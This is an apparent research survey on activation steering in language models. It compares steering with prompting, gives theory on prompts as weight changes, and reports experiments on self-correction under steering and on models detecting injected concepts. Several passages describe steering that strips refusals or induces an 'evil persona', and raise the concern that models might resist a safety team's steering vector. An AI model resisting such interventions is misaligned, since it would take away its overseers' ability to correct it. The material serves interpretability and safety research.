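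The next table compares the four-token vectors with vectors that act on the whole prompt and reply. All of them were trained by contrasting replies with and without the concept. The last three rows give the AxBench-style score on maths problems with prompts of about 1,000 tokens.

| Test | Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench (0 to 2) | Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
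| | Vector on all tokens | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| | Vector on four prompt tokens | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |
| School maths (% correct) | No steering | 79.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| | Prompting | 61.0 | 88.6 | 93.4 |
| | Vector on all tokens | 5.6 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| | Vector on four prompt tokens | 50.3 | 66.8 | 79.2 |
| Concept in maths answers (0 to 2) | Prompting | 1.03 | 1.33 | 1.47 |
| | Vector on all tokens | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
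| | Vector on four prompt tokens | 0.39 | 0.58 | 1.08 |

A model steered at every token can hardly solve a maths problem, while the four-token vectors, which stop at the end of the prompt, preserve roughly 64 to 82% of the unsteered accuracy. Prompting preserves more. It also expresses the concept best in the long maths prompts, where the four-token vectors do poorly on the two smaller models.

Steering all tokens does have an advantage when the text opposes the steering. Bao and colleagues rewrote requests to tell the model to avoid the target concept. Prompting was the easiest to override, and vectors applied to all tokens were the hardest. A vector applied to only a few prompt tokens was less resistant than the strongest all-token vectors, but it gave a better balance between resistance and accuracy on general-knowledge and maths questions.

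Bao and colleagues also say that a vector made for all tokens can't simply be applied to a few prompt tokens instead, because the best directions for the two uses differ and the strength has to be tuned again. The success of Prefix Steering seems to conflict with this, but Zhu and Zhu chose a new strength for each duration, and they tested refusal, tone and answer format, while AxBench tests specific subjects. It may be easier to start a refusal than to keep a model mentioning a subject such as bridges.

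### What carries the effect forward

Zhu and Zhu offer two explanations for why the effect lasts after steering stops. The steering may leave behind an internal state that influences the rest of the reply, or it may change the first words, which then influence the rest as any earlier text would. In a transformer, a lasting internal state has to be in the key-value cache, since the model discards everything else. If only one token is steered, that state would consist of the token's altered entries and any changes they cause in the entries of later tokens.

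Their experiments don't distinguish between the two, as Zhu and Zhu say themselves, because a steered model always has both the altered cache and the words it has written. To separate them, you would have to mix steered and unsteered runs:

| | Opening words from the steered reply | Opening words from an unsteered reply |
|---|---|---|
| Final prompt token steered | Prefix Steering | Only the internal state differs |
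| Final prompt token not steered | Only the words differ | Ordinary model |

In each case, the researcher prefills the reply with the opening words, recomputes the cache and lets the model continue without further steering. If "Sorry" leads to a refusal even when no token was steered, the words are enough to cause one. The internal state is enough if the steered model returns to a refusal after an opening such as "Here is how". Both could be true, and the words and the internal state could also have a larger effect together than either has alone.

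Testing the answer formats would be more informative. A researcher could have an unsteered model write its reasoning for a maths problem, then steer the final prompt token and run the model over that same reasoning. The researcher would compare the probabilities of a boxed and a plain answer just before the last line. Any difference from the unsteered run must come from the cache, since the words are identical. Running an unsteered model over reasoning written under steering would test the effect of the words alone.

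There is some evidence that a brief intervention could have a lasting effect through either the cache or the words already written. Loos and Eberle's cache experiments showed that an unchanged model can pick up habits of style from the prompt's cache alone, though that cache came from a fine-tuned model and not a steered one. Vitenko tested the words by training Qwen3-8B on reasoning it had written while steered. Without steering, the trained model used 33.2% fewer tokens on a new set of maths problems, while training on its own shortest correct reasoning reduced token use by only 0.2%. The steered text must have contained the shorter style in a form the model could learn, but learning from thousands of examples is easier than picking up a style from the first line of a reply. For refusals, the words are probably enough, because a reply that begins with "Sorry" rarely goes on to help. It's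 harder to see how ordinary algebra would lead a model to leave out a box several hundred tokens later, so the cache may matter more there.

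## Are prompting and steering two forms of the same change?

If steering and prompting often give the same results, they may be changing the same thing in the model. Bigelow and colleagues argue that both change the model's belief in a concept, meaning the probability that the model's behaviour implies. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that a prompt has the same effect on a token as a small change to the model's weights plus a steering vector made for that token.

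### Examples as evidence, steering as a prior

Bigelow and colleagues' theory is about in-context learning, a kind of prompting in which the prompt contains worked examples and the model continues the pattern. For instance, the examples might be questions answered as a certain persona would answer them. A chat model rarely gives the persona's answer without examples, but nearly always does after seeing enough of them.

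Let $c$ be the concept (the persona), $c'$ its absence, and $x$ the examples. Bayes' rule in logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

The left side is the log-odds of the concept. On the right, the first term is the prior (how likely the concept was before any examples), and the second is the evidence from the examples.

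If every matching example counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to their number $N$. Earlier studies found that later examples help less, roughly following a power law, so Bigelow and colleagues let the $n$-th example contribute $A/n^{\alpha}$. The sum over $N$ examples is then approximately

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{A}{n^{\alpha}} \approx \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\,N^{1-\alpha} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

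(In this section $\alpha$ is this exponent, and $m$ is the steering strength.)

For steering, they rely on the linear representation hypothesis. If a concept has a direction $d$ in the activations, a simple classifier can read its log-odds as $d \cdot h$ plus a constant. Adding $m\,d$ to the activation $h$ raises that reading by $m\lVert d\rVert^2$, whatever the text says. Bigelow and colleagues treat this constant shift as a change in the prior. Since real steering vectors only approximate $d$, they replace $\lVert d\rVert^2$ with a fitted number $a$. With $b$ for the unsteered prior, the formula is

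$$\text{log-odds} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

and the probability of the persona's answer is the sigmoid of the log-odds, $1/(1+e^{-\text{log-odds}})$.

With made-up values of $a = 1$, $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the evidence is the square root of the number of examples, and the probabilities are as follows.

| Matching examples | No steering | $m = 1$ | $m = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
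| 0 | 2% | 5% | 12% |
| 4 | 12% | 27% | 50% |
| 9 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| 16 | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| 25 | 73% | 88% | 95% |

The model switches to the persona when the log-odds reach zero, which happens at

$$N^*(m) = \left[-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

The switching point is 16 examples without steering, 9 at $m = 1$ and 4 at $m = 2$. The same vector can seem weak or strong depending on the prompt. Raising $m$ from 0 to 2 adds only 10 percentage points with no examples, but 46 with nine. Bigelow and colleagues think this matters for safety, because a small change in either the prompt or the steering could suddenly change the behaviour of a model that is already near the switching point.

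### How well the formula fits

The main tests used five sets of 1,000 yes/no questions, each about one persona (a personality trait or outlook that chat models normally don't express). "Yes" matched the persona for half the questions and "No" for the rest, so a vector that only made "Yes" more likely wouldn't have raised the score. Bigelow and colleagues gave the models between 0 and 128 examples at each steering strength and averaged the results over 100 random sequences of examples. They then fitted the formula's four parameters, $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$, to the 725 averages for each model and persona. They fitted the formula ten times, each time leaving out two or three neighbouring strengths and predicting the results for those.

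The predictions had an average correlation with the model's behaviour of 0.98 on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.97 on Gemma-2-9B. For the switching point, the correlations were 0.97 for Llama and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen. Llama-3.1-70B switched after only a few examples, but the formula fitted it equally well (0.98).

In another test, which involved no persona, the model had to label financial sentences as positive, neutral or negative. The examples swapped the labels, so the model had to learn their new meanings. This took many more examples, and the correlation was 0.96. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that models already tend to express, such as an interest in science.

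The high correlations are slightly weaker evidence for the formula than they seem. Many of the 725 values are close to 1 because the models adopt a persona after relatively few examples, and most of the held-out steering strengths lay between strengths used for fitting. Predicting the switching point is a harder test. Still, the formula could easily have failed. If steering had changed how much a model learned from each example, the learning curves would have changed shape, but they mostly just shifted.

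Bigelow and colleagues' derivation also covers prompts that mix matching and contrary examples. The evidence is then $\gamma N^{-\alpha}$ times the difference between the number of matching examples and the number of contrary ones. In the made-up case, 12 matching and 4 contrary examples give a probability of 12%, the same as 4 matching examples alone. Mixed prompts would be a good test of whether examples work as evidence, but the experiments used only examples that matched the concept.

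### Where the formula stops working

The formula works only within a limited range of steering strengths. On Llama-3.1-8B, the range was −3 to 3 for three of the personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two. With much stronger steering, the probability of the persona's answer moved towards 50%, even after many examples. A stronger prior should have made that answer almost certain. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that very strong steering pushes activations outside the region where the model represents the concept linearly.

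In some models, such as phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. These models may represent the concept non-linearly or not at all, or the method may have produced a poor vector. In the models where steering worked, it usually worked at only one or a few layers.

The theory also treats every concept as either present or absent, and it describes average behaviour better than individual answers. Bigelow and colleagues tested it only with difference-in-means vectors. Because $N$ counts examples, the formula doesn't cover an ordinary written instruction. You could treat an instruction as a fixed amount of evidence, but then it would add a constant to the log-odds, just as steering does. So the fit shows only that the effects of steering and examples add up on the log-odds scale. It doesn't prove that steering changes the prior in particular, though "prior" is a reasonable name for whatever doesn't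 depend on the examples.

### A prompt as a change to the weights

Dherin and colleagues start from what happens inside one transformer layer. Let $u$ be the output of attention at some token when the prompt is missing, and $u + \delta$ the output when it is there. The MLP begins by multiplying this vector by a weight matrix $W$. To get the same result without the prompt, you can change the matrix by

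$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,u^\top}{\lVert u\rVert^2}$$

Since $u^\top u = \lVert u\rVert^2$, multiplying $\Delta W$ by $u$ gives $W\delta$, so

$$(W + \Delta W)\,u = Wu + W\delta = W(u + \delta)$$

The only condition is that $u$ isn't zero. $\Delta W$ has rank one, so every column is a multiple of the same vector. Dherin and colleagues prove that no smaller change to the matrix (measured by the sum of the change's squared entries) gives the same match.

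For example, let $W$ be the identity matrix, $u = (2, 0)$ and $\delta = (0, 1)$. Then

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the changed matrix turns $(2, 0)$ into $(2, 1)$, as the prompt would have done. If the next token has $u = (4, 0)$, the same change adds $(0, 2)$, and if it has $u = (0, 3)$, the change does nothing. The prompt's real effect on those tokens may be quite different, so in general each token needs its own $\Delta W$.

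In a real transformer, the residual stream also carries the output of attention around the MLP, and changing $W$ doesn't affect that path. The full theorem therefore includes a second change, which adds $\delta$ to the bias at the end of the MLP. A bias is a vector that the MLP adds to its output, so this second change amounts to a steering vector for one token at one layer. Making both changes at every layer gives exactly the same model output for that token as the prompt does.

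Dherin and colleagues checked this on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, and the activations agreed to about one part in a million. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, derived the changes for every token position in layers with the usual order of normalisation, and confirmed that different positions need different changes. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) proves a similar result for the layers of Google's Gemma models, provided that a certain vector inside the MLP has no zero entries.

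The model's weights don't actually change when it reads a prompt. Dherin and colleagues say that the equivalent computation is "never performed on the hardware". Their proof doesn't depend on how attention works, because a rank-one change to a matrix can reproduce the effect of any change to its (non-zero) input. The proof therefore holds even if a recurrent network replaces attention.

The experiments give some further evidence that the changes resemble learning. In the linear regression model, adding examples to the prompt reduced the error in much the same way as fine-tuning on them did, and the implied weight changes pointed in similar directions to the fine-tuning updates. But the model was small and the task was simple.

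### From one vector per token to one vector for all

To get a reusable steering vector from the theorem, you have to replace the separate vectors with one. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, take their average:

$$\bar\delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i$$

The average has the smallest total squared error of any single vector, and Mazzawi and colleagues see this as the reason difference-in-means steering works. The argument applies most directly to vectors made by running the same text with and without an instruction, but most steering vectors come from contrasting texts. Heyman and Vandeputte found that a prompt's effect varies greatly from token to token, so even the best single vector can be a poor match for most tokens.

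Mazzawi and colleagues tested a fixed change, with one vector and one matrix per layer, on Gemma 3 1B. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Instruction in the prompt | Fixed change, no instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100 | 100 |
| French to English | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Spanish to English | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| Naming a country's capital | 79.0 | 47.6 |
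| Looking up one of 32 invented entries | 100 | 91 |

The fixed change also made toxic sentences about as harmless as the prompt did, though it preserved their meaning less well. For the invented entries, accuracy dropped a lot when the test questions were formatted differently from those used to compute the change. Because the change includes matrices, these results don't show what a steering vector could do alone.

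Two papers from 2026 connect weight changes and steering more directly. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares a small shift $\Delta h$ in the activation entering an MLP with a small change in the MLP's weights. For a single matrix, the two have the same effect if $W\Delta h = \Delta W\,h$. The shift can also approximately reproduce weight changes in most of the MLP, but reproducing changes to its last matrix requires steering after the MLP. The approximation error grows with the square of the size of the change.

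Adila and colleagues also trained a form of steering that came within 0.2 to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning on average. However, the vector it added depended on the current activation, which made it more flexible than steering with a constant vector. Even this kind of steering can't make every change that new weights can. Suppose a layer outputs $x + F(x)$, where $F(x)$ comes from the MLP and points in the same direction as $x$. Changing the MLP's last matrix can give $x + 2F(x)$, while steering after the layer can only scale the whole sum, for example to $2x + 2F(x)$.

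Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, turn a weight change into a steering vector by asking how the activation $h$ would move if the weight change were switched on gradually. If $s$ is the strength of the weight change, then for small $s$

$$h(x, s) \approx h(x, 0) + s\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial s}(x, 0)$$

The derivative acts as a steering vector, and the bound on the error grows with $s^2$. But the derivative depends on the input $x$, so Kunda and colleagues average it over a set of inputs, much as Mazzawi and colleagues average the effect of a prompt. Averaging gives both methods a vector that works on any text, but the match is not exact.

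### Equal answers and equal computation

Bigelow and colleagues show that examples and steering can have equal effects on an answer, at least on average and for simple choices. In the made-up case, 16 examples without steering and 4 examples with $m = 2$ both give 50%. They don't show that the model reaches the answer the same way in both cases. They assume that examples move the activation in the same direction as the steering vector, but they fit their formula only to the answers.

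A side experiment by Bigelow and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that prompting and steering make the same change. They computed steering vectors from prompts with different numbers of examples, and the vector's direction changed abruptly with the first example. The vectors made with examples also had a weaker effect than a vector of the same length made without them, which the researchers found counterintuitive and couldn't explain. A more direct test would be to add examples while holding the activation's component along the steering vector at its original value. If the examples no longer changed the answers, they would have to be working through that direction, but if they still did, they would have another way to produce the same answer.

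Dherin and colleagues establish a stricter equivalence, but only for one token at a time. With the right changes to its weights, a model without the prompt has the same activations after every layer as the prompted model, and gives the same answer. The two models still compute those activations differently, because attention reads the prompt in only one of them. Their key-value caches also differ, since only the prompted model has entries for the words of the prompt. If the user then asks for the third word of the instruction, the prompted model can look it up. The other model needs a new change to its weights, and calculating that change requires running the model with the prompt.

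## Why does a model trained on text treat an activation change differently?

It's tempting to say that a model handles prompts better than vectors because it learned from text and never saw activations. That isn't quite right, since layer 17 of a transformer never reads a token. It reads activations, and it read them at every step of training. What training fixes is where those activations come from. If $s_1, \dots, s_i$ are the tokens up to position $i$, then in training the activation at layer $\ell$ is always

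$$h_i = F_\ell(s_1, \dots, s_i)$$

and training adjusts the weights so that the layers above turn $h_i$ into a good prediction of the next token. Steering replaces $h_i$ with $h_i + \alpha z$, and no training example links that activation to a correct next token.

This alone doesn't make steering special. A model computes new activations whenever it reads a new sentence, and it usually handles them well. But in training, whenever an activation pointed towards bread, something in the text had caused it, such as the word "bread" or a mention of flour and an oven. The later layers could rely on that connection because it never failed. When a researcher adds the bread vector to a sentence about a clock, it fails. So what is new to the model is an activation that its context did not produce. (Dropout, which randomly sets some activations to zero during training, is a partial exception, but random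 noise of this kind doesn't carry a concept.)

If the steered activation $h_i + \alpha z$ is close to one that some prompt could have produced, the later layers should respond much as they would to that prompt. If it is far from all such activations, nothing in training determines the later layers' response.

### Could any prompt give the same state?

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts produce different activations at the last token with probability 1 when the model's initial weights come from a continuous random distribution.

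The squared distance between any two prompts' activations is a function of the model's weights. A transformer is built from real-analytic functions, which equal their own Taylor series near every point, so this distance is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that has no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights where the two activations differ. To illustrate the second case, in a model with two weights, prompt A might give the activation $\theta_1^2$ and prompt B might give $\theta_1\theta_2$. These agree only if $\theta_1 = 0$ or $\theta_1 = \theta_2$, which are two lines in a plane, and a random point has zero probability of landing on either. Training moves the point, but a finite number of ordinary gradient steps can't move a region that has volume onto a set that has none.

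A single activation vector at one position is enough to identify a text, whereas the previous argument relied on the whole key-value cache. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. They also used an algorithm to recover prompts from activations. It tries tokens at the first position until the activation matches, keeps that token and moves to the next position. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without an error.

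Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, apply the same mathematics to steering. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space. To match a prompt, a steered activation would have to land exactly on one of those points. Mishra and colleagues prove that this has probability zero for both random and difference-in-means vectors.

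Steering can make one prompt's activation match another's at a single position. For example, suppose we subtract the activation at the colon after "Tell me about clocks." from the one at the colon after "Tell me about bread.", then add the difference to the clock prompt at its colon. The result is exactly the bread activation. But at the next token, the layers below the steered one still attend to cache entries for "clocks", so that token's activation differs from the one in the bread prompt. Mishra and colleagues prove that such a forced match almost surely breaks at the next position.

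Their proof for difference-in-means vectors assumes at least two prompts on each side of the contrast, and no position where all the prompts on one side have the same token. They say all practical sets of prompts meet these conditions. The prompts behind Lindsey's bread vector don't, because they consist of one bread prompt and a fixed template, so the proof doesn't cover that vector. The conclusion probably still holds, because the vector would match another prompt's activation only by coincidence.

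Both results also assume exact real numbers. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, and at 16 bits each, they can form $2^{65{,}536}$ different activations. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, possible prompts outnumber possible activations once prompts reach about 3,900 tokens. On real hardware, some prompts of that length must therefore share an activation at a given layer, though no search could realistically find them.

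### No exact match or no near match

The lack of an exact match has almost no bearing on behaviour. The theorem for random vectors holds at any steering strength, even one too small to change a word of the reply. A model's output varies continuously with its activations, so a steered state close enough to a prompted one leads to nearly the same probabilities, and a near match would be enough for steering and prompting to have the same effect. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work, but their experiments are relevant.

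They steered three models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters away from refusing or towards an evil persona, with ten prompts for each, and ran the recovery algorithm on the steered activations. It failed at the first token every time, because no token gave an activation close to the steered one. When they took the nearest token at each position anyway, they mostly got the original prompt back, even with strong steering. Given that recovered prompt, the model wrote its unsteered reply. Nikolaou and colleagues had already proved for weak steering that the original token is still the nearest if the added vector is shorter than half the distance between the two closest candidate tokens.

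The nearest prompt the search found was the original one, which leads to a different reply from the steered one, so total distance is a poor measure of how well a prompt matches the effect of steering. Suppose an activation has two numbers, one that identifies the token and one that determines whether the model refuses. The original prompt gives (10, 0), and steering moves it to (10, 3). Another prompt gives (2, 3), which has the same effect on refusal but is 8 away from the steered state, while the original is 3 away. A better test would compare only the parts of the activation that affect the reply.

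The same problem affects another of their experiments. Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 harmful questions, each with a steered answer, before the test question. With 32 or more examples, the Llama model often stopped refusing, yet its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew. They conclude that the examples and the vector work by different mechanisms. That may be true, but 64 examples also change the activations a lot in ways unrelated to refusal, and the measured distance includes those changes.

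An automatic prompt optimiser, an instruction to copy the steered reply, and a learned prefix of 1 to 15 vectors also failed to reproduce the steered activations. The prefix result is the most revealing, because the theorem covers only prompts made of real tokens and so doesn't rule out a match by a learned prefix. But the searches may have been too weak to find a near match.

Better evidence comes from working in the opposite direction, from prompt to intervention. Heyman and Vandeputte trained an intervention to copy a prompt's activations, and the resulting state was closer to the prompted state than the state produced by a reworded prompt. So some steered states closely match states that a prompt can produce. Whether an ordinary difference-in-means vector leads to such a state probably depends on its strength and on what else it contains.

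### What a steering vector carries

Ye and colleagues varied the text and the position, and found that the best steering vectors encode what the model is about to do. The table gives the average success rate for each of the six combinations.

| Text used to make the vector | Activation at the last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that asks for the behaviour | 48% | 33% |
| Prompt and an answer that shows it | 25% | 43% |
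| Answer alone | 22% | 20% |

At the last token of a finished answer, the behaviour is in the text but the model has no more of it to produce, and vectors from there worked poorly. Averaging over the prompt and answer worked much better. Ye and colleagues explain this by the positions inside the answer, where a model writing in an emoji-heavy style is still preparing the next emoji. They tested this by computing a direction $u$ from states just before the behaviour and removing it from the averaged vector $v$:

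$$v_{\text{ablated}} = v - \frac{v^\top u}{\lVert u\rVert^2}\,u$$

Success fell from 52% to 31% on Gemma-2-9B, from 53% to 33% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 23% to 15% on Llama-3.1-8B.

A further experiment used 16 tasks that required the model to complete a relation, such as giving the antonym of "big". Vectors taken just before the answer made the model apply the relation to new words far more reliably than vectors from text that already contained the answer, where the task was complete. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the first kind of vector came from one token and the second was an average over several.

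Ye and colleagues also measured how much of the activation just before a reply is unrelated to the behaviour. They compared pairs of prompts that ended in the same question and the same opening words of an answer, only one of which asked for the behaviour. The two activations had a cosine similarity of 0.82 on Qwen, 0.77 on Gemma and 0.55 on Llama. Subtracting the activation from the prompt that didn't ask for the behaviour made a large difference to averaged vectors.

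| Model | Nothing subtracted | Negative examples subtracted | Same ending subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 29% | 60% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 35% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41% | 58% | 73% |

(All these scores use the best layer and strength found for each vector, so they show what a vector can do and not what someone would get with settings chosen in advance.)

Lindsey's recipe also subtracts prompts with the same ending, but this makes the bread vector depend on which 100 words are in the baseline. If $\bar a_X$ is the average activation for a set of words $X$, then switching to another set $X'$ changes the vector by

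$$z^{X'} - z^{X} = \bar a_X - \bar a_{X'}$$

Bread doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so changing the baseline shifts the vectors for every concept by the same amount. If all the baseline words were foods, the bread vector would lose most of what bread has in common with rice and cheese, and a vector for "justice" would include a push away from food. The averages of two random sets of 100 words would differ much less, by about 14% of the typical spread between single words ($\sqrt{2/100} \approx 0.14$).

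When researchers inject a concept and ask the model about it, every vector they inject includes a component from the baseline. That component could influence the model's answers whatever the concept is. Researchers can check for this by rebuilding the vectors with a different baseline and seeing if the model responds in the same way.

### What a steering vector lacks

A word in the prompt has a position, and the text around it shows who wrote it. Chat models receive conversations with markers that separate the system prompt, the user's messages, the model's own replies and the output of tools such as a web search, and developers train the models to use these markers. The model should usually follow the system prompt when it conflicts with the user, and should treat text from a web page as information rather than instructions. If a retrieved page says "write only about bread", the model can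 attend to the markers around that sentence and ignore the instruction.

A steering vector has no position or marker of its own, so it takes on those of the token it is added to. If a researcher steers a sentence in the user's message, the bread content reaches later positions from the user's message. If the researcher steers the reply, the content appears where the model normally prepares its next word.

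Some steering vectors are taken from just before a reply, in a run where the model had already read a request and was about to carry it out. Any weighing of who made the request happened in that earlier run, so the steered run skips it. This is an inference from how the vectors are made, and none of the studies described here tested it directly. But it would help explain why, in Bao and colleagues' tests, a request to avoid a concept easily overrode a prompt but not a vector applied to every token.

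In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) raise the concern that models resistant to steering could resist a safety team's vector as much as an attacker's, because they have no way to tell the two apart. The researchers didn't test this with safety-related vectors.

### How later layers change an added vector

Even without a label, later layers change the vectors they receive. In most current models, each layer partly undoes what the previous layer did. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured what every layer adds to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers' additions pointed in partly opposite directions, mostly in the first two-thirds of the model. Their cosine similarity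 averaged about −0.2 and fell as low as −0.4. GPT-2 and Phi did not show this pattern.

Patrawala and colleagues tested whether one layer responds to another by scaling a layer's addition up or down before it reached the next layer. Doubling the addition made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and removing it often made the next layer push in the missing direction.

The correction depends on direction. If a small change $\Delta$ lies along a direction to which the next layer responds with $\lambda\Delta$, what remains afterwards is

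$$\Delta + \lambda\Delta = (1+\lambda)\,\Delta$$

With $\lambda = -1$ nothing is left of the change, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ it grows by half. Where correction occurred, Patrawala and colleagues found that $\lambda$ clustered near both values among the strongest components of the previous layer's output. They suggest, but haven't tested, that a layer outputs several candidate meanings and the next layer, which has attended to more context, removes those that don't fit. At the digits "202" in "1,808,202", for example, the next layer might remove "thousand" and keep "million".

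This correction happens in ordinary text and develops during pretraining, so it can't be a defence against steering. In OLMo 7B it was absent 5% of the way through training and visible at 21%. But it should act on a steering vector too, and Patrawala and colleagues think this may be why some steering needs very high strengths. In their tests, the correction began to weaken once a layer's addition was more than twice its normal size. They scaled the layers' own outputs rather than adding concept vectors, so the connection to steering is plausible but indirect.

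*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) added concept vectors and tracked their effect through later layers. The steered residual stream became more similar to the unsteered one, and the component along the added vector shrank exponentially. The growing similarity alone is weak evidence of correction, because growth in the residual stream can also cause it. If an unsteered state has length 10 and steering adds a shift of 5 at right angles to it, the cosine similarity between the steered and unsteered states is 0.89. If later layers then lengthen the unsteered state to 40 without changing the shift, the similarity rises to 0.99. The shrinking component is better evidence, because the residual stream's growth can't cause it. A layer with $\lambda = -0.1$ would keep 90% of the shift, and ten such layers would keep 35%. But the effect may persist even if the component along the bread vector shrinks,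 because later layers may have turned it into something else, such as a higher score for "loaf".

Very small changes may have almost no effect. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) describes "activation plateaus", where the later layers hardly respond to a small shift. It also finds that models respond differently to shifts along directions that seem to represent features than to shifts along comparison directions. The later layers may be correcting errors, they may just be robust to small changes, or they may be moving unusual activations back towards the range that text produces.

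Steering at high strength can make replies incoherent, and *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) found a trade-off between control and fluency when steering the type of question a model asks. At moderate strength the damage can be small. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier results in which steering at a strength of 1 lowered scores on a general-knowledge test by only a couple of percentage points. It also cites cases where the same vector worked on some inputs and had the opposite effect on others.

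A common explanation for the incoherence is that strong steering pushes activations outside the range that text produces. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) offers some support. Its model has layers that keep only the strongest entries of a sparse code, so they can discard unusual parts of a steered activation. As steering got stronger, this model's fluency fell more slowly than an ordinary model's, and its best concept score was higher, at about 0.23 compared with 0.18. But the difference in architecture could also affect fluency in other ways.

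### Models that return to the question

A large model sometimes goes off topic and then corrects itself when the steering is strong enough to have a clear effect but too weak to produce gibberish. McKenzie and colleagues asked five models to explain topics such as how to calculate a probability, while steering every token of the reply towards an unrelated subject. They set the strength of each vector so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B began explaining probability through standing, sitting and lying positions, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. The second attempt scored 75, though it brought in a law from optics.

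Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its replies and improved in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved in less than 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 replies. The count includes only restarts that the model announced, so it misses quiet returns to the topic.

Off-topic words alone can cause a model to restart its answer, so a steered model that restarts may not be reacting to its altered activations. McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the off-topic opening as a prefilled reply. It restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those attempts were better. The steered model restarted in only 2 to 3% of the matching cases, and about half of those attempts were better. We would expect this from the training argument, because internet text contains many examples of people noticing a mistake in what they have just written, from which a model can learn to react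 to off-topic words, but nothing comparable for a change in activations.

The words already in the context may not fully explain why the text improves after a restart. McKenzie and colleagues took 447 replies in which the model had recovered and compared the text after the restart with text from two other conditions, all under the same steering. The model scored 8.7 for relevance when it wrote from scratch, 30.4 when it continued an on-topic opening of matching length, and 54.5 after its own restart. They conclude that on-topic context accounts for about half of the improvement, and that the model's own correction may be better context than a generic opening or may involve some internal mechanism. Selection could also explain part of the gap, because the 447 replies were chosen for having recovered and the continuations in the other two conditions weren't selected this way.

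There is some evidence for an internal self-correction mechanism. Switching off 26 features associated with self-correction reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, while switching off random features didn't reduce successful recoveries. But the 26 features are a mixed group, and some may have more to do with phrases like "wait" than with noticing a problem.

Prompting had a much larger effect. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 31.7% of replies when told to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic. Training on written examples was less useful. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on answers that went off topic and then corrected themselves. It restarted more often under steering, but its new attempts were no more likely to improve on the first ones. The model was not steered during that training, and they suggest that training under steering might teach a model to resist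 it.

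## Can a model notice that a concept was injected?

A steered model that drifts off topic can notice this by reading its own words, as Llama-3.3-70B sometimes seems to have done when McKenzie and colleagues steered it. To test whether a model can notice the steering itself, researchers have to ask it before the vector has changed any of the text. Lindsey did this in an experiment that first appeared in October 2025. It used concept injection, which means steering with the vector of a known concept to test what the model reports about its own state.

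### The injected-thoughts experiment

In the prompt, the user says they are an interpretability researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind, and that they will do so on half of the trials, with the other half as controls. The model's turn is prefilled with "Ok." The user then asks, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" On injection trials, the vector acts from just before this question to the end of the reply.

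Besides bread, Lindsey's 50 test words include volcanoes, secrecy and xylophones. The experiment tested layers throughout each model and four injection strengths, with 50 trials for each combination. A trial counted as a success if the model gave a coherent reply, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. Another Claude model graded the replies.

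Claude Opus 4.1, the newest model in the study, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, and the best strength, which was 2, though 4 worked about as well. With only 50 trials, this result is compatible with a true success rate of 11% to 33%, and picking the best of many settings slightly inflates the observed rate. The model never claimed an injection in 100 trials without one, which is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 3%. The difference between injection and control trials is still much too large to be due to chance.

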